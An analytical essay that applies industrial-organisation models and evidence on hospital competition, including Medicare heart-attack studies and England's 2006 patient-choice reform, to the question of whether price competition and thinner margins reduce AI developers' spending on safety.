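# Price competition, profit margins and safety investment at AI developers

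## The claim and the terms needed to test it

AI developers such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google train large general-purpose models and sell access to them by subscription or by the token (a fragment of text that a model reads or writes). They also spend money to keep these models from doing harm, by testing for dangerous abilities, training models to refuse dangerous requests and monitoring what users do. One worry in AI governance is that competition will weaken this work. The argument is that if rivals force prices down, developers will earn less on each sale and spend less on safety.

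Published versions of the worry often concern speed more than price. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write in the second *International AI Safety Report* that a developer who delays a release for extra testing risks losing market share to less cautious competitors. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) makes the stronger claim that competitive pressure "systematically" undermines safety investment when speed gives a decisive advantage. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) claims only that fierce competition may distort the costs and benefits of responsible development. Companies with high margins can also race to release first, so evidence of a race is not by itself evidence that thin margins harm safety.

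### Four premises

For competition to reduce safety investment by squeezing margins, four things have to be true:

1. Competition lowers developers' margins.
2. Lower margins weaken a developer's reason to invest in safety, or its means.
3. Buyers do not reward safety enough to offset this.
4. No rule sets a floor that developers must meet whatever they earn.

If any one premise is false, the argument fails. Developers could still underinvest in safety, though, because they are racing each other or because the harm falls on others.

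Falling prices alone don't establish the first premise. At Vercel, a software company that offers Claude to developers through its platform, the average price per token fell 13.6 percent in July 2026 while spending rose 37 percent, according to Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money*. Part of that fall may have come from customers switching to cheaper models, and the figure doesn't measure what the tokens cost to produce. Also, not every developer competes on low prices. Fried (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus*, describes a stake in Anthropic as partly a bet that its models will stay good enough to justify premium prices while cheaper alternatives improve.

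The second premise has two readings. A thin margin reduces the profit from each customer won through quality (the incentive effect), and it leaves less money for work that does not pay for itself (the budget effect).

On the third premise, Bengio and colleagues point to external harm, which falls on people who are neither seller nor buyer. When someone uses a model to make sexual images of a person without consent, the victim is harmed but the developer's customer has no complaint. Other failures harm the customer. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) gives the example of a travel agency whose chatbot gives unqualified legal advice about a cancelled booking. This damages the agency's reputation, so the agency will pay for a safer model. In Tsoy's mathematical model, competition generally leads such firms to invest more in safety than would maximise their industry's profit,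 though the company that supplies the underlying AI model may still invest too little. Tsoy does not cover catastrophic risks. The third premise could therefore be false for bad travel advice and true for help with a biological weapon, so it needs to be tested separately for different kinds of harm.

The fourth premise was mostly true a few years ago and is now less so. In 2025, twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks, which are a developer's own rules on the tests and safeguards a model needs at each level of capability. Bengio and colleagues describe most such efforts as voluntary, but they also list early laws, including the EU's AI Act and California's SB 53, which sets transparency requirements for safety frameworks and incident reports. Requiring developers to publish a plan sets a weaker minimum than requiring them to spend money on safety or delay a release. Fear of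 future rules may also restrain developers. One of the 272 experts surveyed for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) expected developers to want to avoid "an AI Three Mile Island", a reference to the 1979 American reactor accident, because of the backlash it would bring.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of routes to catastrophe, also concedes in general terms that competition does not always reduce safety, because incentives, liability, coordination and the benefits of reliable systems can change the outcome.

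### Three margins

"Margin" can refer to several measures, which can move in opposite directions. The *price-cost margin* is what a firm gains from selling one more unit, or the price minus the cost of serving that unit. The *gross margin* is the share of revenue left after the direct cost of serving customers, which for an AI developer is mostly the compute that runs the models. The *operating margin* is the share of revenue left after all running costs, including research and the training of new models.

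A hypothetical developer sells 100 million units a year, of a million tokens each. Between the first year and the second, it cuts its price by a fifth, while better chips and software halve its compute cost.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Price per unit | $10 | $8 |
| Compute cost per unit | $6 | $3 |
| **Price-cost margin** | **$4** | **$5** |
| Revenue | $1,000m | $800m |
| Revenue left after compute | $400m | $500m |
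| **Gross margin** | **40%** | **62.5%** |
| Research, training and other running costs | $300m | $480m |
| Operating profit | $100m | $20m |
| **Operating margin** | **10%** | **2.5%** |

The developer's price fell, but its costs fell faster, so it gained more from each sale. Its operating margin still shrank because it chose to spend far more on research and training. Reports of a price war, a margin boom and a profit collapse could therefore all be true of this company in the same year.

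Gross margin can also be misleading. If the price had fallen to $5 and the compute cost to $2, gross margin would have risen from 40 to 60 percent even though the gain from one more sale fell from $4 to $3. The incentive effect depends on the dollar gain per sale, so a rising gross margin does not by itself refute the first premise.

*Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives Anthropic's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 as $16.8 billion and its adjusted operating margin, which leaves out some items, as 11 percent. That comes to an adjusted operating profit of roughly $1.8 billion. Safety work is one of the running costs, so a developer that doubles its safety team reports a lower operating margin, other things equal. A correlation between operating margins and safety budgets therefore doesn't by itself show which caused which.

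### What counts as safety investment

Safety investment here means whatever a developer gives up to reduce harm from its models. It takes four forms:

- **Money**, for instance payments to outside testers or rewards to people who report flaws.
- **Staff**, above all researchers who could otherwise be improving the product.
- **Compute**, for safety training, for experiments, and for the filters that screen what goes into and comes out of a model.
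- **Delay**, when a developer holds back a finished model for more tests or safeguards.

These forms of safety investment affect margins differently. A filter that runs on every request raises the cost of serving each additional unit, so it directly reduces the price-cost margin. A research team's salaries don't vary with each sale, so they reduce only the operating margin. Delay costs the developer the profit on the sales it misses, which is smaller when the margin is thin. So thinner margins could in principle make delay cheaper but hiring harder, at least if customers come back afterward.

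Definitions in the literature are often narrower. Tsoy measures safety investment by the number of data points that a company collects for safety training. This measure suits an analysis of errors that more training can fix, but it leaves out postponed launches. Safety investment is also hard to separate from ordinary product work. Developers use human feedback to train a model to be helpful and harmless in one process, and an accountant could record the cost as safety spending or product spending.

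Even with a settled definition, "spending less on safety" can mean a smaller share or a smaller amount. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), the outcome of a meeting convened by Singapore's AI safety institute, puts the growth in revenue from frontier models at over 400 percent in a year, or more than fivefold. If a developer spends 10 percent of a $1 billion budget on safety and later 4 percent of a $5 billion budget, the share has dropped by more than half but the amount has doubled, from $100 million to $200 million. Which figure matters depends on the type of safety work. Testing whether a model can help make a pathogen costs the same at a large company as at a small one, so the amount matters there. Monitoring has to grow with use, and research on controlling models arguably has to grow with what the models can do. The Consensus calls for safety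 research to "keep pace" with capabilities, which is a standard closer to the share.

Safety investment may also have always been too low. When harm falls on outsiders, a profit-seeking company has too little reason to prevent it, even if it has no rivals. Evidence that developers underinvest therefore does not show that competition is the cause. The claim is that the same developer would have invested more with a higher profit margin.

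### Why hospitals are a useful comparison

Nobody can observe that higher-margin developer, because frontier AI is close to being one world market with a handful of sellers and has existed for only a few years. Health economists can compare markets because hospital markets are local, so there are hundreds of them, some with one hospital and some with many. The worry about price competition is also old in health care. In *The Emerging Role of Competition in Health Care*, Ginsburg (2026) recalls early concerns that lower prices might signal lower quality, before competitive approaches began to develop in the United States in the late 1970s.

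Hospitals share three features with AI developers. Their mistakes can kill people, many of them do not exist to make a profit, and their buyers struggle to judge quality. A 2026 OECD review of competition in health care notes that several countries gave patients more choice without systematically giving them information on how good each provider was.

That last feature matters because some AI developers also claim a purpose beyond profit. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed for its stock market listing, describes the company as a public benefit corporation, which must balance its stockholders' financial interests against the interests of those its conduct affects and a stated public purpose. Non-profits are the most common type of American hospital, and Gaynor and Town (2011), in *Competition in Health Care Markets*, the main survey of this research, found little sign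 that they price differently from for-profit hospitals. In a study of California hospitals that they review, non-profits with market power provided no more charity care or unprofitable services than for-profits did. In Gaynor and Town's own model, a hospital that values quality for its own sake behaves like a for-profit hospital for which quality costs less to provide. It chooses a higher level of quality, but competition and prices push that level in the same direction as at other hospitals. If the same holds for AI developers, a mission raises the level of safety investment a developer starts from, but competition and prices still push that level in the same direction as at other developers.

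A hospital's mistakes usually harm its own patients, while an AI developer's mistakes may harm people who aren't its customers. Competition should therefore give hospitals a stronger reason to improve quality than it gives AI developers. This makes evidence that competition improved hospital quality less applicable to AI developers than evidence that competition reduced it.

### How hospitals are paid

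Most patients pay little of the bill themselves, so hospital competition depends on who pays for them and who sets the price. In a *fixed-price regime*, a regulator sets the price per patient, and hospitals can compete only on quality and convenience. Medicare, the US federal insurance programme mainly for people over 65, works this way, and England's National Health Service has done so since a reform in 2006. With *market-set prices*, hospitals negotiate prices with buyers and compete on both price and quality. Private insurers in the United States and insurers in the Netherlands buy care this way. The OECD counts few countries with market-set prices and more, including France, Italy, Korea and Norway, where patients choose among hospitals at regulated prices. The UK has tried both systems, as its hospitals could compete on price in the 1990s.

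This variety lets researchers separate the effects of competition from those of lower margins, which occur together in AI. Where prices are fixed, competition can increase without a price war. When a regulator cuts the fixed price, margins fall even though competition hasn't changed. Where the market sets prices, competition can increase and margins can fall at the same time. This last case is the closest to AI, because AI developers set their own prices. The separation is imperfect because a typical American hospital treats both Medicare and privately insured patients, and what it earns from one group may affect the care of the other.

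### Measuring competition and quality

The usual measure of competition in these studies is the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI), which is the sum of the squared market shares of all firms. A town where four hospitals treat 40, 30, 20 and 10 percent of patients has an HHI of 1,600 + 900 + 400 + 100 = 3,000. If the two smallest merge, it rises to 3,400. A monopoly scores 10,000 and five equal hospitals score 2,000, so a higher figure means fewer competitors or more unequal ones.

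Gaynor and Town found that average hospital concentration in US metropolitan areas, excluding the largest, rose from 2,340 on the Herfindahl-Hirschman index in 1987 to above 3,100 in 2006. In 2010, American antitrust agencies adopted 2,500 as the threshold for a highly concentrated market. Tripoli (2026), testifying to Congress for the advocacy group Families USA, classed 90 percent of metropolitan areas as highly concentrated. Monopoly hospitals charge about 12 percent more than hospitals in markets with four or more competitors, according to the Niskanen Center's *The missing half of healthcare choice*.

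The index has a well-known flaw when used to infer cause. A hospital with low costs may both offer high quality and attract most of the town's patients, so concentration and quality rise together though neither caused the other. Some of the better studies avoid this problem by using market shares predicted largely from how far patients live from each hospital, instead of actual shares.

The standard measure of hospital quality is the death rate after a heart attack, adjusted for how ill the patients were. Death is unambiguous, and treatment affects the chance of it. Heart-attack patients also rarely choose their hospital (about half arrive by ambulance, in a study that Gaynor and Town cite), so a good hospital is less likely to look bad just because the sickest patients chose it.

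Heart-attack patients, whom Gaynor and Town call the "canary in the mine shaft", can be used to judge competition even though hospitals do not compete for them. Gaynor and Town argue that a hospital sets one general level of effort as it competes for patients who do choose, such as maternity or orthopaedic patients, and that heart-attack patients get the quality that results.

AI also affects people who never chose a provider, such as the victim of a cyberattack that a model helped to write. Heart-attack deaths help predict how these people will fare only if attention to safety spreads through a developer's work as effort spreads through a hospital. Some of it probably does, since engineers who are careful about one thing tend to be careful about others. But a developer can also sell a more reliable coding assistant while skipping a month of tests of whether its model helps people make biological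 weapons, and its customers would have no way of noticing.

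## How profit margins affect the incentive to invest in quality

Suppose a company earns $4 on each customer after paying the cost of serving that customer, and an improvement to its product would bring in 1,000 more customers. The improvement is worth $4,000, so it pays at any cost below that. Further improvements tend to cost more and attract fewer people. A company that wants only profit keeps improving until

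price-cost margin × customers gained = cost of the last improvement

A larger profit margin gives a company a stronger incentive to raise quality, which is called the incentive effect. Suppose an improvement would bring in 1,000 extra sales. If the company's margin falls to $2 per sale and nothing else changes, the improvement is worth only $2,000 and may no longer cover its cost. *Hospital quality competition under fixed prices* (Gravelle, Santos and colleagues, 2012) applies the same rule to hospitals.

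Competition also makes customers more responsive to quality, because those with a close substitute leave more readily when quality slips and arrive more readily when it improves. The same improvement might now bring in 2,000 people, which at $2 each is again $4,000. Competition lowers the margin and raises the number of customers gained, so their product can rise or fall. Gaynor and Town work out the general case for hospitals that negotiate their prices. Their expression for the net effect has two terms that raise quality and two that lower it, and its sign is unknown without further assumptions. If patients ignore prices, as well-insured patients mostly do, competition raises quality.

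### Two firms on a line

The standard model for illustrating how profit margins affect the incentive to invest in quality goes back to the economist Harold Hotelling in 1929. Two firms stand at opposite ends of a street of length 1. Customers live evenly along the street, and each buys one unit from one of the firms. Travelling costs a customer t per unit of distance. Distance can also represent how badly a product suits a customer's taste. A lower t makes the products closer substitutes, which increases competition.

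A customer who lives at distance x from firm 1 is indifferent between the firms when quality minus price minus travel cost comes out the same at both:

q₁ − p₁ − tx = q₂ − p₂ − t(1 − x)

Solving for x gives firm 1's share of the market:

D = 1/2 + (quality gap − price gap)/(2t)

One extra unit of quality therefore gives the firm another 1/(2t) of the market. Quality q costs the firm kq²/2 regardless of how many customers it serves, so the marginal cost of quality is kq. Each customer costs c to serve.

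If a regulator fixes the price p, the rule becomes (p − c)/(2t) = kq, so

q = (p − c)/(2tk)

Quality rises as the margin grows and as t falls. With k = 1 and a margin of 4, lowering t from 4 to 2 doubles quality from 0.5 to 1.

If the firms set their own prices, each has to weigh a price rise as well. Charging one unit more earns one unit from every customer the firm keeps, which is half the market when the firms are alike. It also drives away 1/(2t) of the market, and each lost customer costs the firm its margin. The two balance when 1/2 = (p − c)/(2t), so the margin equals t. Putting this margin into the rule for quality gives t/(2t) = kq, or

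q = 1/(2k)

Quality does not depend on t, because halving t halves the profit margin but doubles the number of customers a developer gains from a given improvement.

| | t = 4 | t = 2 | t = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Fixed price** | | | |
| Margin | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Quality | 0.5 | 1 | 2 |
| Profit per firm | 1.875 | 1.5 | 0 |
| **Free prices** | | | |
| Margin | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Quality | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
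| Profit per firm | 1.875 | 0.875 | 0.375 |

The cancellation occurs because a firm that improves its product by one unit can raise its price by one unit and keep the same customers. The improvement is therefore worth one unit times half the market, regardless of how readily customers switch.

In this model, a fall in margin does not affect quality when closer competition causes it, but it lowers quality when it has another cause, such as regulation. If the regulator halves the fixed margin from 4 to 2 while t stays at 4, quality halves from 0.5 to 0.25.

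Margins can also fall only so far before the outcome with two equal firms no longer holds. With free prices and k = 1, each firm's profit is t/2 − 0.125, where 0.125 is the cost of quality. Profit reaches zero at t = 0.25, and below that point the margin does not cover the cost of the quality that each firm has an incentive to supply. With fixed prices the limit comes sooner, at t = 1, because the firms spend their whole margin on quality as they try to outdo each other.

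### Changing the assumptions

The exact cancellation depends on simplifying assumptions, and economists have relaxed most of them. *Can competition reduce quality?* (Brekke, Siciliani and Straume, 2016) discusses several, using hospitals, nursing homes and nurseries as its main examples.

The calculation above assumes that each firm chooses price and quality at the same time. In practice, developers often choose quality first, because training settles much of a model's behaviour, while the price can be changed later. A firm that sets quality before price has to expect its rival to respond to an improvement with a price cut, which makes the improvement less profitable. In the two-firm model, quality drops from 1/(2k) to 1/(3k), or from 0.5 to 0.33. But t cancels out of this expression too, so firms hold back on quality by the same amount however close the competition is.

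Unlike making existing firms closer substitutes, adding firms lowers the margin without making customers more willing to switch, so nothing offsets the weaker incentive to invest in quality. In Brekke and colleagues' model of n firms around a circle, the margin is t/n and, with the quality costs used here, quality is 1/(nk). Going from two firms to four cuts quality from 0.5 to 0.25. The result reverses if firms can leave the market. When lower travel costs push prices down, some firms exit, each remaining firm has more customers, and quality ends up higher.

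In the model, the cost of quality doesn't depend on the number of customers. If the market doubles in size, an improvement wins twice as many customers for the same cost, and the chosen quality doubles. Gravelle and colleagues sketch a model of hospitals with fixed prices in which a hospital likewise gains more patients from each improvement when more patients live nearby. For AI developers, a large market strongly offsets thin margins, at least for work done once per model, such as safety training. If the margin halves but an improvement wins twice as many customers, the improvement is as profitable as before.

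Growth does not help in the same way with a filter that runs on every request, because the filter's cost rises with use. In the two-firm model, competition still has no effect on how much quality the firm chooses for such a filter. The firm adds quality until the cost per customer of another unit equals what a customer will pay for it, and that comparison does not depend on t.

Brekke and colleagues summarise an earlier analysis in which competition raises quality even when firms set their own prices. It changes the model by assuming that people care less about saving a little more when they have more money left over. Lower prices then make customers less sensitive to price, so firms stop cutting prices sooner and the margin doesn't fall far enough to cancel the greater reward for quality.

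A software seller can copy its product for almost nothing and can also sell a deliberately weakened version. *Screening in digital monopolies* (Dall'Ara and Sartori, 2026) models a market in which a firm's costs depend only on the best version it develops. A monopolist sells weakened versions to customers who value quality less, so that the others will pay more for the full product. When several firms compete, each commits to a top quality and then sets prices. Their products differ only in quality, so competition drives the price of the second-best product to zero and only the firm with the best one earns anything. The risk of spending heavily and still coming second leads firms to spend less, so the best version is worse than under monopoly, although more customers get it at full quality.

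In this economic model, competition lowers quality even when no one is confused or acting in bad faith. The model assumes that copies are free and that customers pay only for the best product. These assumptions fit AI only in part, because every request to an AI system uses compute and customers do pay for systems other than the best one. But safety training resembles the software in the economic model, since a developer pays for it once and every customer gets the result.

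### Which customers a firm tries to win

In the two-firm model customers respond to a unit of quality exactly as strongly as to a unit of price. Real customers may care far more about one than the other, or notice one far more easily. A formula from 1954 deals with this. Dorfman and Steiner derived it to work out how much a firm should spend on advertising, and Gaynor (2006), in *What Do We Know About Competition and Quality in Health Care Markets?*, applies it to quality:

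spending on quality / revenue = quality elasticity / price elasticity

The quality elasticity is the percentage of customers a firm gains by raising quality one percent, and the price elasticity is the percentage it loses by raising its price one percent.

Take a company that pays $6.50 to make each unit, before any spending on quality. A one percent price rise loses it 4 percent of its customers, and a one percent improvement in quality wins it 0.4 percent. The ratio is 0.1, so it spends a tenth of its revenue on quality. The most profitable price works out at $10, of which $1 goes on quality and $2.50 is margin. Now let competition double the price elasticity to 8. What happens to quality depends on the other elasticity:

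| | Quality elasticity | Price | Quality spending per unit | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.4 | $10.00 | $1.00 | $2.50 |
| Only price response doubles | 0.4 | $7.88 | $0.39 | $0.98 |
| Both responses double | 0.8 | $8.39 | $0.84 | $1.05 |

Margins are about equally thin in the last two rows, yet spending on quality is more than twice as high in one as in the other. A developer's margin is therefore a poor guide to its incentive to invest unless one also knows what its customers respond to. Even when customers' responses to price and quality both double, the firm spends less per unit, because it spends the same share of a lower price. The quality elasticity would have to rise to about 0.93 to keep spending at $1 per unit.

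The formula describes one firm and takes the elasticities as given, so it leaves out how rivals react, and Gaynor calls its use for quality somewhat restrictive. It is most useful for working out which elasticity a particular change has affected. Gaynor's example is the spread of American insurance plans that steered patients toward cheaper hospitals. These plans raised the price elasticity, so quality should have fallen unless the quality elasticity also rose enough to offset this.

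Michael Spence identified a different problem in 1975, which arises even without rivals. When a firm that charges everyone the same price improves its product, it can raise the price only by what the improvement is worth to its marginal customer, the one closest to not buying. Suppose 100 customers value an improvement at $3 on average, but the marginal one values it at $1. The firm can raise its price by only $1 without losing that customer, so the improvement brings in $100. If the improvement costs $200, the firm won't make it, even though it is worth $300 to the customers. If the marginal customer instead values quality more than the average customer does, the firm supplies more quality than its customers on average would choose to pay for. In a numerical example that Gaynor takes from a textbook, a monopolist supplies half the quality that would be best for society.

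Spence's gap doesn't appear in the two-firm model because everyone in it values quality equally. When customers value quality differently, competition changes who the marginal customer is. A monopolist worries about people who might go without the product, while a firm with close rivals worries about people who might switch. If the likely switchers are mostly bargain hunters, both firms will design for them. If they are banks with strict security departments, competition could raise standards for everybody. People outside the market, such as the victims of a fraud committed with the help of a model, are never the marginal customer, and they aren't counted in the average that Spence compared with the marginal customer.

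### Quality that buyers cannot see

Competition doesn't necessarily reduce quality, even when buyers can't see it. If customers in the two-firm model notice only a fifth of any improvement and firms set prices freely, quality falls from 0.5 to 0.1. It is 0.1 whether t is 4 or 2, so the intensity of competition doesn't affect it.

Competition reduces quality when it makes customers more willing to switch over price but not over quality. In the example with t = 4, one unit of quality wins an eighth of the market. If customers become twice as willing to leave over price while their response to quality stays the same, the margin falls from 4 to 2 and quality falls from 0.5 to 0.25. Each customer won is worth less, and an improvement doesn't win more customers to offset this. This is probably the best economic argument for worrying that price competition will reduce safety investment at AI developers,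 because customers can quickly compare prices per million tokens but would find it much harder to compare how thoroughly developers tested for misuse.

In a model by Dranove and Satterthwaite that Gaynor reviews, quality can similarly settle below its best level when buyers know more about price than about quality. A comparison website that lists only prices could therefore make products worse.

Buyers who can't judge quality beforehand may still discover it later, and a healthy margin then gives a firm a reason to maintain quality, because it loses future profit if customers leave. Suppose a firm can save $6 per customer by cutting a corner, and customers find out after a year and leave. If each would have brought in $4 of profit a year for three more years, the firm saves $6 but loses $12, so it does better by maintaining quality. At a margin of $1 a year, it loses only $3, and cutting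 the corner is profitable. Klein and Leffler, and others after them, showed that a price sufficiently above cost can sustain good quality in this way. Gaynor adds a later result by Rachel Kranton that this incentive may not survive if firms can win lasting market share by cutting prices, because they compete away the premium.

Of the theories here, this one gives thin margins the most direct role, because the margin is what the firm stands to lose. It applies only if customers eventually find out about poor quality and care about it. A coding assistant that deletes files meets both conditions quickly. But a developer may never lose a customer because its model gave a stranger useful advice on making a toxin, so the size of the margin doesn't affect that risk through this mechanism.

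Publishing quality scores should usually strengthen the incentive to invest in quality, but Gravelle and colleagues describe an exception. When two hospitals differ greatly in quality, most patients already prefer the better one, and those who are nearly indifferent are mainly people who have badly misjudged the difference. Accurate scores reduce such mistakes, so either hospital can attract fewer patients by improving slightly, and both may then lower their quality. Because the exception requires a large initial gap, it is a weak argument against safety ratings for AI developers of similar quality.

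### Firms that care about quality

The analysis so far assumes that firms want only profit. Gaynor and Town concluded that a mission doesn't change the direction in which a hospital responds to competition, but they assumed that an extra dollar of profit is worth the same to a rich hospital as to a poor one. Brekke and colleagues drop this assumption and find that a mission can change the direction.

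Brekke, Siciliani and Straume assume that a provider values quality for its own sake, and that an extra dollar matters less to it the more profit it already has. An earlier version of their paper (2014) called the second assumption risk aversion. Because the provider values quality for its own sake, it raises quality past the most profitable level, and the last improvements lose money. When competition lowers prices and profit shrinks, each dollar matters more to the provider, so it cuts some of the quality that was losing money. The smaller margin and customers' greater readiness to switch still cancel exactly, as before, so the net effect is lower quality.

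The two-firm model can show the size of the effect. If a firm's satisfaction is half its quality plus the logarithm of its profit, and k = 1, then its best choice of quality exceeds the profit-maximising 0.5 by half its profit.

| | t = 4 | t = 2 | t = 1 | t = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality, profit only | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Quality, firm with a mission | 1.16 | 0.83 | 0.65 | 0.5 |
| Profit, firm with a mission | 1.32 | 0.66 | 0.29 | 0 |

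When competition is weak, the firm with a mission provides more than twice the quality of its profit-seeking counterpart. The difference disappears when competition eliminates profit. The exact numbers depend on the logarithm and the weight of one half, but the direction of the effect depends only on the two assumptions. Both are necessary, because quality stops depending on t if the firm doesn't care about quality or if every dollar is worth the same to it.

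Brekke and colleagues defend the second assumption mainly for small organisations with one or a few owners, such as English care homes, which had 37 beds on average. They think it can also hold for large organisations if managers' pay depends on profit, or if the firm is close to breaking even and raising outside money is expensive. An AI developer whose leaders sincerely want safe models fits the first assumption. Its investors determine whether it fits the second. A developer that can raise billions on its prospects doesn't depend on this year's profit, so competition would harm its safety work in this way only if it lowered those prospects.

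When prices are fixed, an organization's mission can also weaken its financial incentive to improve quality. *Hospital Competition and Quality with Regulated Prices* (Brekke, Siciliani and Straume, 2009) studies hospitals where each additional patient costs more to treat than the last. A hospital that cares about its patients may keep attracting them even when treating another costs more than the price. If competition makes patients more responsive to quality, each improvement brings in more of these loss-making patients, which gives the hospital a financial reason to improve less. But the hospital also has a reason to improve more, because it can help more people, and either effect can be larger. An AI developer that charges a flat monthly fee could face a similar problem with its heaviest users, who may cost more in compute than they pay. Attracting more of them through better quality would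 lose money unless they brought in revenue later.

Lower quality doesn't leave customers worse off if prices fall enough. In the example above, going from t = 4 to t = 2 means each customer loses 0.33 in quality but saves 2 in price. Brekke and colleagues show that competition can raise total welfare even as it lowers quality. With safety, however, the lower price compensates only the people who pay it, not those harmed by a model that someone else was using.

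### Telling the incentive effect from the budget effect

The firm with a mission gives up quality as its profit shrinks because of the budget effect. Measuring this effect requires different figures from measuring the incentive effect. The incentive effect depends on the price-cost margin and on what customers respond to, so it doesn't apply to harms that customers neither see nor care about. The budget effect depends on total profit and access to finance. It matters most for those same harms, because preventing them earns nothing and relies on a firm's goodwill.

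High borrowing costs could also lead a firm that seeks only profit to spend less on quality. This doesn't happen in the two-firm model, where the firm pays for quality and collects its revenue at the same time. If the firm had to pay a year earlier and borrow at 20 percent, each dollar spent on quality would have to bring in at least $1.20, so the firm would skip some improvements that a firm with its own cash would make.

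A one-off loss, such as a fine or a failed investment, separates the effect of lower profit from the effect of a lower margin, because it reduces profit without changing the margin or the customer base. In the two-firm model at t = 4, a loss of 0.5 leaves the profit-seeking firm's quality at 0.5, while the firm with a mission cuts its quality from 1.16 to 1.00. A cut in a regulated price lowers both the margin and profit, so either effect could explain a later fall in quality.

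## Hospital competition when prices are fixed

In the two-firm model with a fixed price, competition raises quality as long as the price exceeds the cost of treating one more patient. Economists have tested this prediction mainly on American Medicare patients and on English hospitals after the 2006 reform.

### Heart attacks under Medicare

Until the late 1990s, most research on hospital competition measured costs and prices. *Is Hospital Competition Socially Wasteful?* (Kessler and McClellan, 1999) identified only two economic studies of how competition affected patients' health, and both counted only deaths in hospital. Kessler and McClellan followed nearly all elderly Medicare patients outside rural areas who entered hospital with a new heart attack in 1985, 1988, 1991 or 1994, tracking each for a year. They measured competition with predicted market shares and compared each postal area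 with itself over time, which removes the influence of any feature of an area that stays the same, such as a long-established medical school.

From 1991 on, patients in the least competitive quarter of areas were 1.46 percentage points more likely to die within a year than patients in the most competitive quarter. That gap equals 4.4 percent of the one-year death rate for all the patients in 1994, which was about a third. Hospital care in the least competitive areas also cost about 8 percent more. In the 1980s, competitive areas spent more on each patient, and most of the differences in death rates were too small to distinguish from chance.

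The results depended on how competition was measured. When Kessler and McClellan used a conventional index built from actual market shares, competition seemed to raise costs in both decades. They attributed this partly to good hospitals attracting patients who were sicker, and so more expensive to treat, than the records showed.

The same hospitals also treated privately insured patients at negotiated prices, and Kessler and McClellan thought that competition for those patients could change how doctors treated everyone. They attributed part of the change between the 1980s and the 1990s to the growth of health maintenance organisations, insurance plans that bargain with hospitals. Medicare's prices weren't completely fixed, since it paid more when a hospital chose an intensive treatment such as bypass surgery. The study is good evidence that competition helped Medicare patients in the 1990s,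 but weaker evidence that fixed prices were the reason.

Other American results vary. *Death by Market Power* (Gaynor, Moreno-Serra and Propper, 2011) cites work by Kessler and Geppert in which competition reduced heart-attack deaths only among high-risk patients, and a study by Mukamel and colleagues that found no effect on deaths from all causes. Gowrisankaran and Town (2003) applied methods similar to Kessler and McClellan's to the Los Angeles area and got the opposite result, with Medicare heart-attack and pneumonia patients more likely to die where hospitals faced more competition. They argued that Medicare paid Californian hospitals too little for treating heart attacks, in which case a hospital that attracted more of these patients through better care would have lost money.

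### The English reform of 2006

England is a cleaner test because the government fixed the price of nearly all hospital care at about the time it gave patients a choice of hospital. Until then, family doctors had sent most patients to a local hospital that had a contract with the area's purchasing body, which negotiated prices and volumes every year. From January 2006, doctors had to give patients who needed planned treatment a choice of five hospitals. The government set a price for each procedure, adjusted it for local wages and the severity of the illness, and paid hospitals for the patients they attracted.

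English hospitals are public and have no shareholders, but their managers had reasons to want more patients. According to Gaynor and colleagues, the fixed payments made up over 60 percent of hospital income in 2006. Managers could lose their jobs for poor performance, and hospitals that performed well could earn the right to keep their surpluses. Patients responded to quality. Between 2003 and 2007, hospitals with low heart-attack death rates gained more patients for planned treatment than hospitals with high rates, and the distance their patients travelled increased more.

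A simple comparison of death rates before and after the reform would be misleading, because heart-attack care was improving everywhere. In the records that Cooper, Gibbons and colleagues (2011), in *Does Hospital Competition Save Lives?*, analysed, the share of patients who died within 30 days fell from 15.6 percent in 2002 to 12.0 percent in 2008. A *difference-in-differences* design compares how much different places changed over the same period. Suppose one town has four hospitals and another has only one:

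| Heart-attack death rate | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Town with four hospitals | 15% | 11% | −4 points |
| Town with one hospital | 14% | 12% | −2 points |
| **Difference between the changes** | | | **−2 points** |

The town with one hospital shows roughly what would have happened without competition, so only 2 of the 4 points count as an effect of the reform. This estimate is right only if both towns would have improved equally without the reform. Researchers can't observe that directly, but they can check whether quality was changing at the same rate in both kinds of town before the reform. No hospital in England was completely exempt from the reform, so both research teams tested whether quality improved more where markets were less concentrated.

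Gaynor, Moreno-Serra and Propper compared 162 general hospitals in 2003 and 2007. Death rates were higher where hospitals had more competition before the reform, but lower there afterwards. The estimates in the 2011 working paper imply that a 10 percent lower HHI reduced the heart-attack death rate by 2.46 percent, or about a third of a percentage point from an average of 13.2 percent. Deaths from all causes fell by a smaller proportion, and this result hardly changed when Gaynor and colleagues left out heart attacks. Hospitals with more competition achieved these reductions without spending more, and they sent patients home slightly sooner. Competition had no measurable effect on waiting times or on infections with MRSA, a bacterium that resists common antibiotics.

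Cooper, Gibbons and their co-authors followed 433,325 heart-attack patients from 2002 to 2008 and tested whether the trend in death rates changed after mid-2006. Where competition was one standard deviation stronger (a typical difference between places), the death rate fell 0.31 percentage points a year faster. By this estimate, the death rate fell 0.39 points a year faster in a market with four equal hospitals than in a market with two. Cooper and colleagues estimated that this meant about 300 fewer heart-attack deaths a year in total.

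When Gaynor and colleagues convert their result to similar units, they get 0.33 points a year, which is almost the same. But they spread the gain over four years starting in 2004, although patients could not choose among five hospitals until 2006. The two teams also studied the same reform with the same national hospital records, so a flaw in either could have distorted both results.

### Whether competition caused the improvement

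Hospitals have close rivals mainly in and around cities. If heart-attack care improved faster in cities after 2006 for some other reason, such as a new treatment that reached large hospitals first, both teams could have mistaken the improvement for an effect of competition.

Cooper and colleagues checked for this by replacing their measure of competition with an indicator of whether the local hospital market was in a city. The estimated effect was half as large and could have been due to chance. They also tried a measure of competition among local secondary schools, which is also stronger in dense areas but shouldn't affect heart attacks, and found almost no effect. The school result is reassuring, but the city estimate is too imprecise to rule out an effect as large as the one they attributed to competition.

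Death rates in more and less competitive areas moved in parallel before the reform when competition was defined by the study's preferred measure. But under three of seven alternative measures, death rates had been falling slightly more slowly in competitive areas, so some of the later improvement could be those areas catching up.

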